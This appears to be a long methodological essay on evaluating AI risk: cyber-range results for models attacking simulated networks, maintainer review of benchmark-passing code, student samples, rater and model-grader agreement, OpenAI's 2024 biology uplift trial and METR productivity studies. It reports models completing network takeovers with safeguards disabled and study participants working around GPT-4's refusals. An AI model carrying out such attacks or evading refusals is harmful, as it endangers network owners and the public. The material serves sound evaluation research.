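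The figures for Mythos Preview show the same problem. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the seven that failed averaged about 18 steps, not far past halfway. The overall average of 22 therefore combines complete attacks with partial ones. A reader needs the number of completed attempts to judge the chance of a full takeover, and the step at which each failed attempt ended to find out what stops a model.

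A low completion rate isn't reassuring if attackers can start again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and failures have no consequences, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The number of attempts an attacker can make, and whether a failed attempt leads to detection, may matter more than the success rate of a single attempt.

Testing a whole sequence can also hide what a model can do. The original Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. But it got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the result doesn't show whether it could have attacked the industrial systems. The updated version later finished 3 of 10 attempts. Starting some attempts after the difficult step would have tested the two abilities separately, just as supplying DNA let the laboratory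 trial test virus production in people who had failed at cloning.

### What the ranges leave out

Both ranges started with the attacker already inside the network, so they didn't test breaking in. They also had no active defenders, and models weren't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the tests couldn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

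A defender can stop an attack at any point, so the risk of being caught applies at every step rather than just once. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting someone who ends the attack. The chance of getting through all 32 unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19%. A model that finishes 60% of its attempts on an undefended network would then finish only about 12%. The 5% is invented, and a careful model might avoid detection better than that, but even a small risk at each step becomes a large one over a long attack. Detection also makes retries much less useful.

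AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a research company with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. It published results in December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't interrupted. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes out of 12 suggest a true success rate of at least about 78% under the same conditions.

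These conditions still left out much of a real attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team or incident responders. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. AISI's mistake in setting up the network let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers, a step it had meant to test. AISI plans to correct this and to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

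The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That floor applies only to this test range, because someone at a real company might notice the attack.

Real networks can also be easier targets than the simulation. Zero Energy had no real users for an attacker to deceive and none of the old, neglected systems that many companies still run. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models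 could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Because of what the simulation omits, its results are a poor guide to well-defended companies but a much better guide to companies where nobody monitors the network.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

In software, evaluators often leave out the last step, when someone decides whether to use the code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an AI agent a real problem from an open-source project and runs automatic tests on the code it writes. In a real project, a maintainer also has to read the proposed change (a pull request, or PR) and agree to add it.

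In 2026, METR followed up an earlier small study with a more direct test of whether maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes a benchmark's tests. Four people who maintain three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, after allowing for inconsistency in their own decisions. If that rate applied to an agent that scored 60% on the benchmark, the agent would produce an acceptable change for only about 30% of the problems.

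The earlier study helps explain why maintainers reject working code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that agents' code often worked but needed more effort before anyone could use it. Researchers checked the code by hand for faults such as missing documentation and too few tests, as well as for code that didn't work, and compared their verdicts with the automatic tests. The study covered only 18 tasks from two projects, so its exact figures are less reliable than the general finding.

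METR doesn't treat the 2026 result as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had no chance to revise their work. Human programmers usually get comments from a maintainer and try again. If maintainers accepted half of the changes at first and agents could fix half of the rest after one round of comments, maintainers would accept 75% in total. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may need fewer corrections.

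How much the missing step matters for safety depends on the target behaviour. A benchmark that leaves out maintainer review will overestimate how much useful work an agent can do unaided, and so how quickly AI could speed up legitimate software projects. An agent trying to hide a flaw in someone else's program would also have to get past a maintainer. But a criminal who writes malicious software for a single attack needs it to work only once and doesn't care whether it is well documented, so the automatic test may be close to the real one in that case.

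## Can students stand in for the people who matter?

Even if a trial covered every step of an attack, its results would depend on who took part. Developers want to know about terrorists and fraudsters, but most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, and the email trial used only students.

Researchers use convenience samples in place of people who are scarce or expensive to recruit, such as virologists and practising lawyers, and people they can't recruit at all, such as terrorists and professional criminals. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much.

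Researchers can check whether law students are a good substitute for lawyers by hiring twenty lawyers, giving them the same tasks, and seeing whether AI helps them as much. They can only partly check whether students are a good substitute for attackers. Penetration testers, who break into computer networks with the owners' permission, have many of an attacker's skills, and so do trained virologists. A trial with these people can show how much AI helps someone with the right skills, but they don't share an attacker's wish to do harm or willingness to risk prison.

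### Which differences change the effect?

Students differ from attackers in many ways, but a difference distorts the measured uplift only if it changes how much AI helps. If fraudsters write better emails than students and both groups gain 20 percentage points from a chatbot, a trial on students measures the gain correctly, even though it underestimates fraudsters' success rates.

Skill in the subject could raise or lower uplift. An experienced fraudster already writes convincing emails and has little to gain, while critics of the laboratory trial think people with some training might benefit before novices do. Uplift may therefore be greatest for people with intermediate skill, who can use a model's help and still need it.

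Persistence can also raise or lower how much a chatbot helps. In the three-step fraud, retries reduced the benefit of better emails, but a chatbot that made retries faster helped a lot.

Having more money can increase how much people gain from AI, because they can buy the best models and hire someone to customise them, but it can also reduce the gain, because they can hire a specialist who makes the model unnecessary. In a team, one member who is good with AI can help all the others, so the team's uplift may be closer to that of its best user than to the average. Describing a student sample as cautious, or as a worst case, therefore requires an argument about the particular task.

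### Carrying an average to another group

Suppose researchers sort people into types, such as those who have practised using AI and those who haven't. Write τₖ for the average uplift of type k, measured as a difference, and pₖ for that type's share of the target group, the people whom the evaluation is meant to be about. The average uplift in the target group is

τ(target) = Σ τₖ × pₖ(target)

The same sum with the sample's shares gives the average the trial will measure. In this invented example, one average is almost twice the other.

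| | Uplift | Share of sample | Share of target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpractised users | 5 points | 80% | 30% |
| Practised users | 20 points | 20% | 70% |
| Average uplift | | 8 points | 15.5 points |

The average uplift is 8 points in the trial (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20) but 15.5 in the target group (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20). If both types gained equally, a trial on students would give the right average for any mix of the two.

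Researchers who know the shares can correct the average by reweighting. They count each unpractised participant as 0.375 of a person (30% / 80%) and each practised one as 3.5 people (70% / 20%), which turns 8 points into 15.5. The corrected estimate is less precise because 70% of the weight now falls on a fifth of the sample. If individual results vary equally in both types, 100 weighted participants give about as precise an estimate as 39 unweighted ones. These weights apply only to differences. To estimate a ratio for the target population, researchers have to weight each type's ratio by that type's share of the successes that would occur there without AI.

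Reweighting also assumes that people of the same type gain equally, whichever population they come from. If practised criminals gain more than practised students, for instance because they spend longer on the task, the corrected average is still too low.

A survey of the profession could supply the shares for lawyers, but nobody has a census of attackers. Evaluators can still calculate the share at which their conclusion would change. In the example, the average uplift is 5 + 15q points, where q is the practised share, so it exceeds 10 points if more than a third of the target group is practised. It is more useful to debate whether that share is plausible than whether students are "representative".

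Reweighting cannot correct for a type of user who is missing from the sample. Suppose the target group is 30% unpractised users, 60% practised users and 10% trained specialists, and the trial included no specialists. The first two types contribute 13.5 points to the average uplift. The specialists' own uplift could in principle be anything from −100 to 100 points, and they contribute a tenth of it, so the average could be anywhere from 3.5 to 23.5 points. Researchers can narrow that range only by making assumptions about specialists or by testing some.

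Readers can't attempt any of this unless they know who took part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. Under it, developers would describe the people whose scores they compare with a model's, and how those people were recruited. To reweight an uplift trial, readers would also need its results for each type of participant.

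### The quarrel over college sophomores

Social scientists have argued about student samples for decades. David Sears's 1986 article *College Sophomores in the Laboratory* complained that social psychology had come to rely on undergraduates doing academic tasks in laboratories. Sears argued that, compared with older adults, students have less settled attitudes, stronger cognitive skills and a greater tendency to comply with authority. Psychologists might therefore have overestimated how easily people in general are swayed.

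Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan extended the complaint to whole societies in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010). They cited an analysis of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population. Even basic perception varied between societies, including how strongly people experienced a well-known illusion in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. American undergraduates were among the most susceptible, while San foragers in the Kalahari were barely affected.

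*On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research* (Robert Peterson, 2001) examined how often research results change when the participants do. It compared students with other adults on 65 relationships covered by 30 earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). The effects often differed in size and sometimes in direction, with no systematic pattern. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to student results, and Peterson advised them to repeat the work with non-students before generalising.

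James Druckman and Cindy Kam replied to the critics in *Students as Experimental Participants* (2011). They argued that a student sample causes a problem only if the size of an effect depends on a characteristic that hardly varies among students. If the characteristic does vary, researchers can estimate how the effect changes with it, and Druckman and Kam showed with simulated data that this works even in lopsided samples. They thought critics should have to name the characteristic that makes students misleading in a given study. Their argument matches the transport formula, under which students are adequate if uplift is the same for every type, or if the sample includes every type and researchers measure each participant's type.

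*Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) compared 27 survey experiments with repetitions on different samples, covering about 100,000 responses. Results from convenience samples generally matched those from nationally representative ones, and the main reason appeared to be that the treatments affected different kinds of people in much the same way.

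This finding seems to contradict Peterson's, which may be because the comparisons were different. Peterson's meta-analyses pooled separate studies, so the procedures could differ as well as the people. Coppock and colleagues compared results from the same experiment on different samples, so their work is better evidence of what changing only the people does.

But their reassurance may not apply to AI trials. In a typical survey experiment, participants read a short text and give an opinion, which nearly any adult can do. Using a language model well takes more skill, as the Oxford medical trial showed. Druckman and Kam's demand for a characteristic that changes the effect is easy to meet here, since subject knowledge and practice with AI are both obvious candidates.

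### The same password task for students and professionals

The tasks in a series of experiments on password storage are closer to those in AI trials, because participants had to produce something that worked. A well-designed website stores only a scrambled version of each password, made so that a thief can't easily work out the original. *Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) describes how researchers asked 40 computer science students, 43 freelance programmers and 36 company developers to write the registration code for a social network. The researchers told half the participants to store passwords securely and didn't mention security to the others.

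Twelve of the 20 students who received security instruction stored passwords securely, compared with none of the 20 who didn't receive it. Of the 28 students whose code was insecure, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer. If they were right, the experiment underestimated how securely they would store passwords at work.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this excuse in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired freelancers through an ordinary job site, and almost all of them appear to have believed the job was real. In an early pilot, one freelancer assumed the university-themed task was a student's homework, so the researchers changed it to a site for sharing sports photos.

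The freelancers' code was about as secure as the students', and offering €200 instead of €100 made no detectable difference. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues later repeated the freelancer study, this time telling participants that it was research. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) reports that hiding this in the original study had made no significant difference either.

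These results help address the worry that participants don't take studies seriously, although the samples were too small to rule out modest effects. They are much less informative about attackers, whose motives differ from students' motives far more than freelancers' do.

The company developers wrote more secure code than the students and chose better technical settings than either other group. Evaluators who used the students to estimate how often companies store passwords badly would therefore have overestimated it. But telling participants to store passwords securely helped all three groups. Software with built-in secure storage also helped the students and the company developers, the two groups that tried it. Naiakshina and colleagues conclude that researchers can use students to compare conditions, but not to find out how well professionals perform.

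For AI evaluations, this suggests that a finding that a model helps is more likely to carry over to other people than the success rates with or without it. But an effect can be significant in every group and still differ in size, and a release decision may depend on the size. The company developers also knew they were in a study and worked online, whereas the students worked in a laboratory, so the people weren't the only difference.

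### The password task with AI assistants

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues repeated the task in 2023 and 2024 with 21 students and 80 freelancers (*The AI tool can't make it any worse*, 2026). They told some participants to use an AI assistant, some to store passwords securely, and some to do both. The rest got neither instruction. Participants could use AI even if they weren't told to.

The security instruction again had a large effect. Of the 40 freelancers who began without it, 6 gave passwords some protection in their first submission, compared with 30 of the 40 who had it. This gain of 60 percentage points matches the one among the earlier students, from none of 20 to 12 of 20. The exact match is partly luck, given the small groups, but the large effect persisted despite a change of people, the passage of several years and the arrival of chatbots. The relative increase would have carried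 over badly, because the freelancers' success rate rose fivefold while the students' rose from zero.

The instruction to use AI had much less consistent results.

| Average security score out of 7 | No instruction | Told to use AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0 | 2.4 | +2.4 |
| Freelancers, first submission | 1.3 | 0.3 | −1.0 |

The students' code was safer on average when they were told to use AI, while the freelancers' code was less safe, though not significantly so. Each of these student groups had only five people, so two good solutions would have been enough to produce an average of 2.4. The difference between students and freelancers may therefore be due to chance. The results still show that it is risky to generalise from a handful of students, even about the direction of an effect.

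Researchers may also learn more by recording participants' programming experience than by recording whether they are students. In an earlier experiment, 307 users of the code-sharing site GitHub completed three security tasks. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), by Naiakshina and colleagues, reports that programming experience made a significant difference to the quality of their work, but whether they described themselves as students or professionals made none. Many students have years of experience and some professionals have little, so occupation can be a poor guide to experience.

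### Practice with AI

In AI trials, one such characteristic is AI literacy, or skill in using AI systems. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning. AI literacy would then be a moderator, a characteristic that changes the size of an effect.

The biosecurity study suggested that practice could help users get much more from a model. In the worked example, average uplift rises from 8 points to 15.5 if the practised share of users grows from 20% to 70%, with no change in the model.

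There is little direct evidence that AI literacy changes uplift. Hong and colleagues tested whether models helped some participants in the laboratory trial more than others at growing cells, the only core task with enough successes to analyse. The models' effect did not vary significantly with participants' earlier use of language models (p = 0.12), experience of biology (p = 0.27) or scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning (p = 0.90).

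That is weak evidence that these characteristics don't matter. The models' effect on cell culture was 13.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. If the researchers had split participants into two equal halves, practised and unpractised, the margin of error on the difference in uplift between them would have doubled to about 30 points. A true gap of 15 points, as in the worked example, would have had only about a one in six chance of reaching statistical significance.

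The participants may also have been too alike. They had taken the same course on language models, which would have narrowed any gap in AI literacy, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. Druckman and Kam accept that a sample can mislead when a characteristic hardly varies within it, because researchers then can't learn how an effect changes with that characteristic.

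The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest that researchers can screen for AI literacy when recruiting, randomise separately within each level of experience, train everyone, or adjust for it afterwards. Training everyone changes the question, because the study then measures how much a model helps people who have had that training, and they may resemble next year's users more than today's. Randomising within levels keeps the groups balanced and gives a separate estimate for each level, but it requires more participants.

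Experience also needs to be measured carefully, because some people in paid online studies of programmers can't program at all. Yardim and colleagues received 1,455 applications from freelancers but contacted only 118, largely because so many applicants couldn't program in Java, the language the task required. Naiakshina and colleagues tested 16 screening questions in a survey of 249 people, including under conditions that gave respondents a reason to cheat, and recommend six of them. Instead of asking participants how experienced they are, AI trials could use a similar short test in which they have to get a correct answer from a model.

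### Choosing people for a particular threat

Whether novices are the right participants depends on the threat. They suit a trial of whether a model lets many more people attempt an attack. But as critics of the laboratory trial point out, testing novices doesn't show whether the model helps people who already have some training.

Suppose AI raises the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points for each of 100,000 novices and by 2 points for each of 500 trained people. Each group then adds ten successes on average. These invented figures show why it is hard to settle whether trials should use novices or experts. Detecting a rise from zero to 0.01% among novices would take roughly 80,000 people with AI and as many without. In practice, evaluators have to give novices an easier task and infer the effect on the real one, which makes the trial more dependent on its proxy task.

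Zhang and colleagues recruited different kinds of novice to represent different threats. But the people without scientific training did different tasks from those with technical backgrounds, so the study can't show which kind of novice gains more from a model. To find that out, researchers would have to give both groups at least some of the same tasks.

Average results can also hide the risk when only a few people can exploit a model. Suppose AI does nothing for 990 people out of 1,000 but raises the other ten's chance of success from 1% to 51%. The average uplift is only half a percentage point, but it amounts to five more successful attacks. If a trial drew 150 people at random from a large population with the same proportions and gave 75 of them AI, there would be a 47% chance that the AI group included nobody whom AI helps. With a student sample, the chance might be higher. Paskov and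 colleagues note that policy decisions often depend on such rare or hostile behaviour rather than on average effects.

Reporting the best performers separately helps a little. Zhang and colleagues, for example, also plot the average for the top half of each group. But some people reach the top half through luck, and even the best novices in a group may be nothing like a trained attacker.

Researchers would learn more by recruiting a much larger share of capable people than the population contains. If all 150 participants were of this rare type, a rise from 1% to 51% would be easy to see. They could then multiply that increase by the share of attackers they believed to be that capable, and readers who disagreed could substitute their own estimate.

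## How much do ratings depend on the rater and the scale?

Even a trial with ideal participants needs someone to score their work. In the email trial, using different raters or a pass mark of 8 out of 10 instead of 7 could have changed the uplift measured from the same emails.

### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers usually check raters by having two of them score the same work. The percentage of matching verdicts can make them look more consistent than they are. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 answers as harmful, but only 5 of the flagged answers are the same. They agree on 90 answers, the 5 they both flag and the 85 that neither does. Two people who each flagged a tenth of the answers at random would agree on about 82. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

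κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For scales with several points, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

High agreement shows that raters apply the same standard, but that standard may be wrong. Suppose an email's score is the sum of three things: its effectiveness on a pensioner, its polish, and the rater's individual taste. Polish affects every rater's score equally but is unrelated to effectiveness. If polish has twice the standard deviation of effectiveness, and taste has the same standard deviation as effectiveness, two raters' scores will correlate at 0.83, but each rater's scores will correlate with effectiveness at only 0.41.

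Averaging over more raters removes the effect of individual taste but not the effect of polish, so even a thousand raters would raise that correlation only to 0.45. A chatbot that improved only polish would raise its users' scores, and the raters would agree about the gain.

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, compared how well several kinds of rater agreed. They wanted to know how often chatbots comfort people instead of helping them, for example by telling someone who has just lost a job to take time to process it without mentioning unemployment benefits. They wrote 230 requests for advice or support, collected 4,134 answers from 18 models, and scored every answer themselves without knowing which model had produced it.

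Raters scored each answer from 0 to 3 on up to three measures: how far it advanced the user's goal, whether it dealt with any obstacle (such as an eligibility cut-off), and how far comfort had replaced help. For the last measure, they imagined deleting every purely supportive sentence and judged what was left. Two outside raters, recruited through the online panel Prolific, also scored 191 of the answers, and two language models scored all of them. The table gives the weighted kappas.

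| Who is compared | Answers | Advances the goal | Deals with obstacles | Comfort displaces help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two outside raters | 191 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Outside raters with Ariel and Laban | 191 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Outside raters with the two models | 191 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 with Kimi K2 | 4,134 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Ariel and Laban with GPT-4.1 | 4,134 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
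| Ariel and Laban with Kimi K2 | 4,134 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Ariel and Laban give little weight to their agreement with each other, because two people who write a scoring guide together will almost inevitably agree. The outside raters are better evidence because they show that people who didn't write the guide can apply it. But nobody followed real users to find out whether those who received higher-scoring answers made better decisions.

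Raters can also agree on how models rank but disagree on how often they fail. Across nine models, the outside raters' failure rates put the models in almost the same order as Ariel and Laban's (a rank correlation of 0.94). For the most capable group of models, however, the outside raters found a failure rate of 8.3%, while Ariel and Laban found 4.2%. The sample is so small that this difference comes from only one or two answers. The difference wouldn't matter to someone choosing between models, but it would matter to a developer who would release a model only if it failed less than 5% of the time.

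### Expertise and disagreement

Some work needs an expert rater. Most people can judge whether a message sounds threatening, but few can judge whether medical advice is safe. In the small study of medical chatbots described earlier, laypeople rated all three favourably, while physicians' ratings differed clearly between them. Adding more laypeople would have made their average rating more precise but would not have helped identify poor answers.

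Experts disagree too. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that outside judges may lack subject knowledge and have biases that make their verdicts inconsistent. They cite a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, in which experts differed widely over how much AI adds to biological risk and what to do about it.

When raters disagree, one of them has made an error only if the question has a single answer. If one rater says a program runs and another says it doesn't, researchers can run it to find out who is wrong. If raters disagree over how to apply a scoring guide, they may be able to resolve it by discussion. Ariel and Laban discussed every answer on which their scores differed by two points or more.

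The same procedure would lose useful information in the email trial. Suppose five students score an email 3 and five pensioners score it 9. The average of 6 is below the pass mark, although the email convinces the people a fraudster would send it to. With nine students and one pensioner, the average would be 3.6 and the pensioner's score would look like a mistake. When raters differ because the work affects them differently, evaluators should report each group's scores separately and recruit enough people from each group to do so.

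Expert disagreement about a risk that nobody can yet measure is also informative, and averaging hides it. If half the experts put the chance of a disaster at 1% and half at 19%, reporting only the average of 10% would wrongly imply that they agree.

### Can a model do the rating?

A language model can grade thousands of answers, but it may apply a different standard from people. In Ariel and Laban's study, the outside raters agreed much more with other people than with the models. On two of the three scores, the two models also agreed with each other more than either did with Ariel and Laban. This suggests that the models shared some errors, so a second model is a weak check on the first.

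A grader's errors can also hide differences between the systems it grades. In detecting answers where comfort had seriously displaced help, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 77% and Kimi K2 had 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad answers that the grader catches and the share of good answers that it passes. Suppose both rates are 75%, and a model's true share of bad answers doubles from 10% to 20%. The grader would report a rise from 30% to 35%, because most of the answers it flags are good. Researchers who know both rates can calculate the true figures, but to find those rates they need reliable scores for a sample of the answers.

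Researchers can check a model grader against facts instead of opinions where an independent record exists. Anthropic had a model read records of sessions with its programming tool Claude Code and label what each session was for. Automatic records showed that code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code. That figure doesn't show how many such sessions the model missed. Researchers also couldn't use those records to check a harder label, such as whether the user or Claude had made the important decisions.

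Raters on an online panel may also paste each answer into a chatbot and submit its rating. Researchers who believe they are checking a model against people would then be comparing two models. Ariel and Laban's outside raters probably didn't do this with a model similar to GPT-4.1 or Kimi K2, because their scores were much closer to Ariel and Laban's own. If researchers have no scores from people they know, high agreement between a panel and a model grader could be a warning sign that the panel used chatbots.

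### What an average score hides

Even perfect raters have to use a scale, and most rating scales are ordinal, meaning that the numbers give the order of the answers but not the distance between them. A plan rated 5 may differ from one rated 4 only in its tidier wording, while a plan rated 9 may work where one rated 8 fails.

Ten answers that all score 5 have the same mean as eight answers that score 4 and two that score 9. If an answer is useful to an attacker only when it scores above 8, the first set contains no useful answers and the second contains two.

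The comparison of means also depends on arbitrary labels. Suppose the raters think a 9 is so much better than a 5 that they relabel the 9 as a 14. The answers stay in the same order, but the mean of the second set rises from 5 to 6.

Ratings can also understate how much AI helps when scores are near the top or bottom of the scale. Experts who score 9 out of 10 unaided can gain at most one point from AI, so a model can appear to help them less than it helps novices even when it helps both equally. If a task is so hard that nearly everyone scores 1, small gains may not show up in the scores.

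Evaluators can avoid treating the steps on a rating scale as equal by counting how many answers reach a threshold. But this count misses any change that doesn't cross the threshold. With a pass mark of 8, the count goes up when an answer's rating rises from 7 to 8, but not when it rises from 2 to 7.

Thresholds also require more participants than full scores do. If scores follow a bell curve and AI raises everyone's score by the same small amount, counting how many of 100 participants score above the median gives about as much information as full scores from 64 participants. If only one person in ten passes, it gives about as much as full scores from 34. But if AI helps a few people greatly and the rest hardly at all, a high threshold may reveal an effect that the mean obscures. Publishing the full distribution lets readers check for both kinds of effect.

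### OpenAI's 2024 biology study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early trial on biological misuse that had most of these problems. The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use the internet and GPT-4, then its best model. GPT-4 is now obsolete, so the study matters mainly for its method.

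Participants wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. An expert scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether the participant had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the score, and a model checked it again. The main measure was accuracy, meaning whether an answer included all the key steps. Anyone who missed a basic step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it.

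| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the gains was statistically significant. An average gain of 0.88 could mean that every expert improved by a little under a point or, far more worryingly, that 22% of them improved by four points and the rest not at all.

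Experts seem to have gained more than students, but they also had a different model. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The study can't show whether expertise or the unrestricted model produced the larger gain.

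The gain in completeness may partly reflect how raters judged the answers. Answers from people with GPT-4 were longer and contained more relevant details. OpenAI acknowledges that people using the internet don't always write down every detail they find, so GPT-4 may have increased what participants recorded more than what they knew. Raters may also have guessed from the longer answers who had used a model, even though nobody told them.

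OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 for accuracy, to find out whether the gains mattered. More people with GPT-4 reached this threshold on almost every task, but again the differences weren't significant. A threshold of 7 gave similar results. OpenAI says that in principle only a 10 represents success, but on four of the five tasks too few people scored 9 or 10 for a useful comparison. The threshold of 8 was therefore a compromise, because a 100-person study couldn't reliably measure differences at the level of accuracy that would be dangerous.

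### The dispute over multiple tests

OpenAI says in a footnote that the gain would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The gain was not significant because OpenAI tested each measure, task and group separately and corrected for the number of tests.

Such corrections guard against false positives, which become more likely as the number of tests grows. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 92%. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 50 results would have to reach the 0.1% level to count as significant.

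A stricter significance level makes a trial much more likely to miss a real effect. With 25 people in each group, a trial that would detect an effect 80% of the time at the 5% level would detect it only about a quarter of the time at the 0.1% level.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should apply lenient corrections and publish both corrected and uncorrected results, because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. OpenAI also weighs the two errors this way in its report, where it describes the evaluation as a possible "tripwire" for dangerous models. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that even "at most a mild uplift" might overstate the study's findings.

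The footnote doesn't establish an effect. The correction is meant to stop researchers from picking, after seeing 50 results, the one that would have been significant alone. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main outcome before the trial, as Hong and colleagues did with theirs, it could have tested that outcome without a correction and treated the rest as exploratory.

Even if the result had been significant, OpenAI would still have been unsure whether to worry, because it says it doesn't know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous, and the study didn't test whether anyone could carry out what they had written. The correction affects how confident readers can be that scores rose, but no statistical test of the scores can show whether higher scores lead to harm.

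### Developers who misjudged their own speed

When people rate how much AI has helped them, they have to compare their work with how it would have gone without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how well programmers do this. The researchers, who work at METR, paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

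The table converts the predictions and results into the time that a task would take with AI if it took 100 minutes without.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Measured result | 119 (95% interval 102 to 139) |

The developers' ratings were wrong even about the direction of the effect. The measured times also came from the developers, who recorded how long they spent on each task. These records were evidently accurate enough to reveal a slowdown that the developers hadn't noticed. They misjudged how long the work would have taken under the other condition.

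Sixteen people working on large projects they already knew well can't represent programmers in general. Only 44% of them had used Cursor, the trial's main AI tool, before the trial. Becker and colleagues warn that the slowdown may not apply to other settings or later models. For anyone who uses self-ratings, the more important finding is that the programmers misjudged the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points, though this too comes from one small group.

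The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, where he thought AI might have saved more time.

### Why the follow-up gave no clear answer

This problem had become much worse by the time METR repeated the experiment. METR (2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks with newer tools. The original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

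METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 60 tasks and 50% on another 40, and all 100 would take equally long without AI. The average saving is 23%. If developers keep 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most out of the study, the average saving on the remaining 70 is about 11%. Even if random assignment works perfectly on those 70 tasks, the study's estimate will be less than half the true saving across all 100.

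Other problems arose after the assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. Developers' own time records had worked in the first trial but became less reliable as people changed how they worked.

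METR believes developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this partly on conversations with participants, and the first trial had shown that participants' estimates were unreliable. When a study's sample excludes AI's keenest users, a null or weak result isn't evidence that AI does little for them, though their enthusiasm is also a poor guide to how much it helps.

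### Speed and value

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, but the wording of a question can change the answer considerably. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about AI's effect on the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

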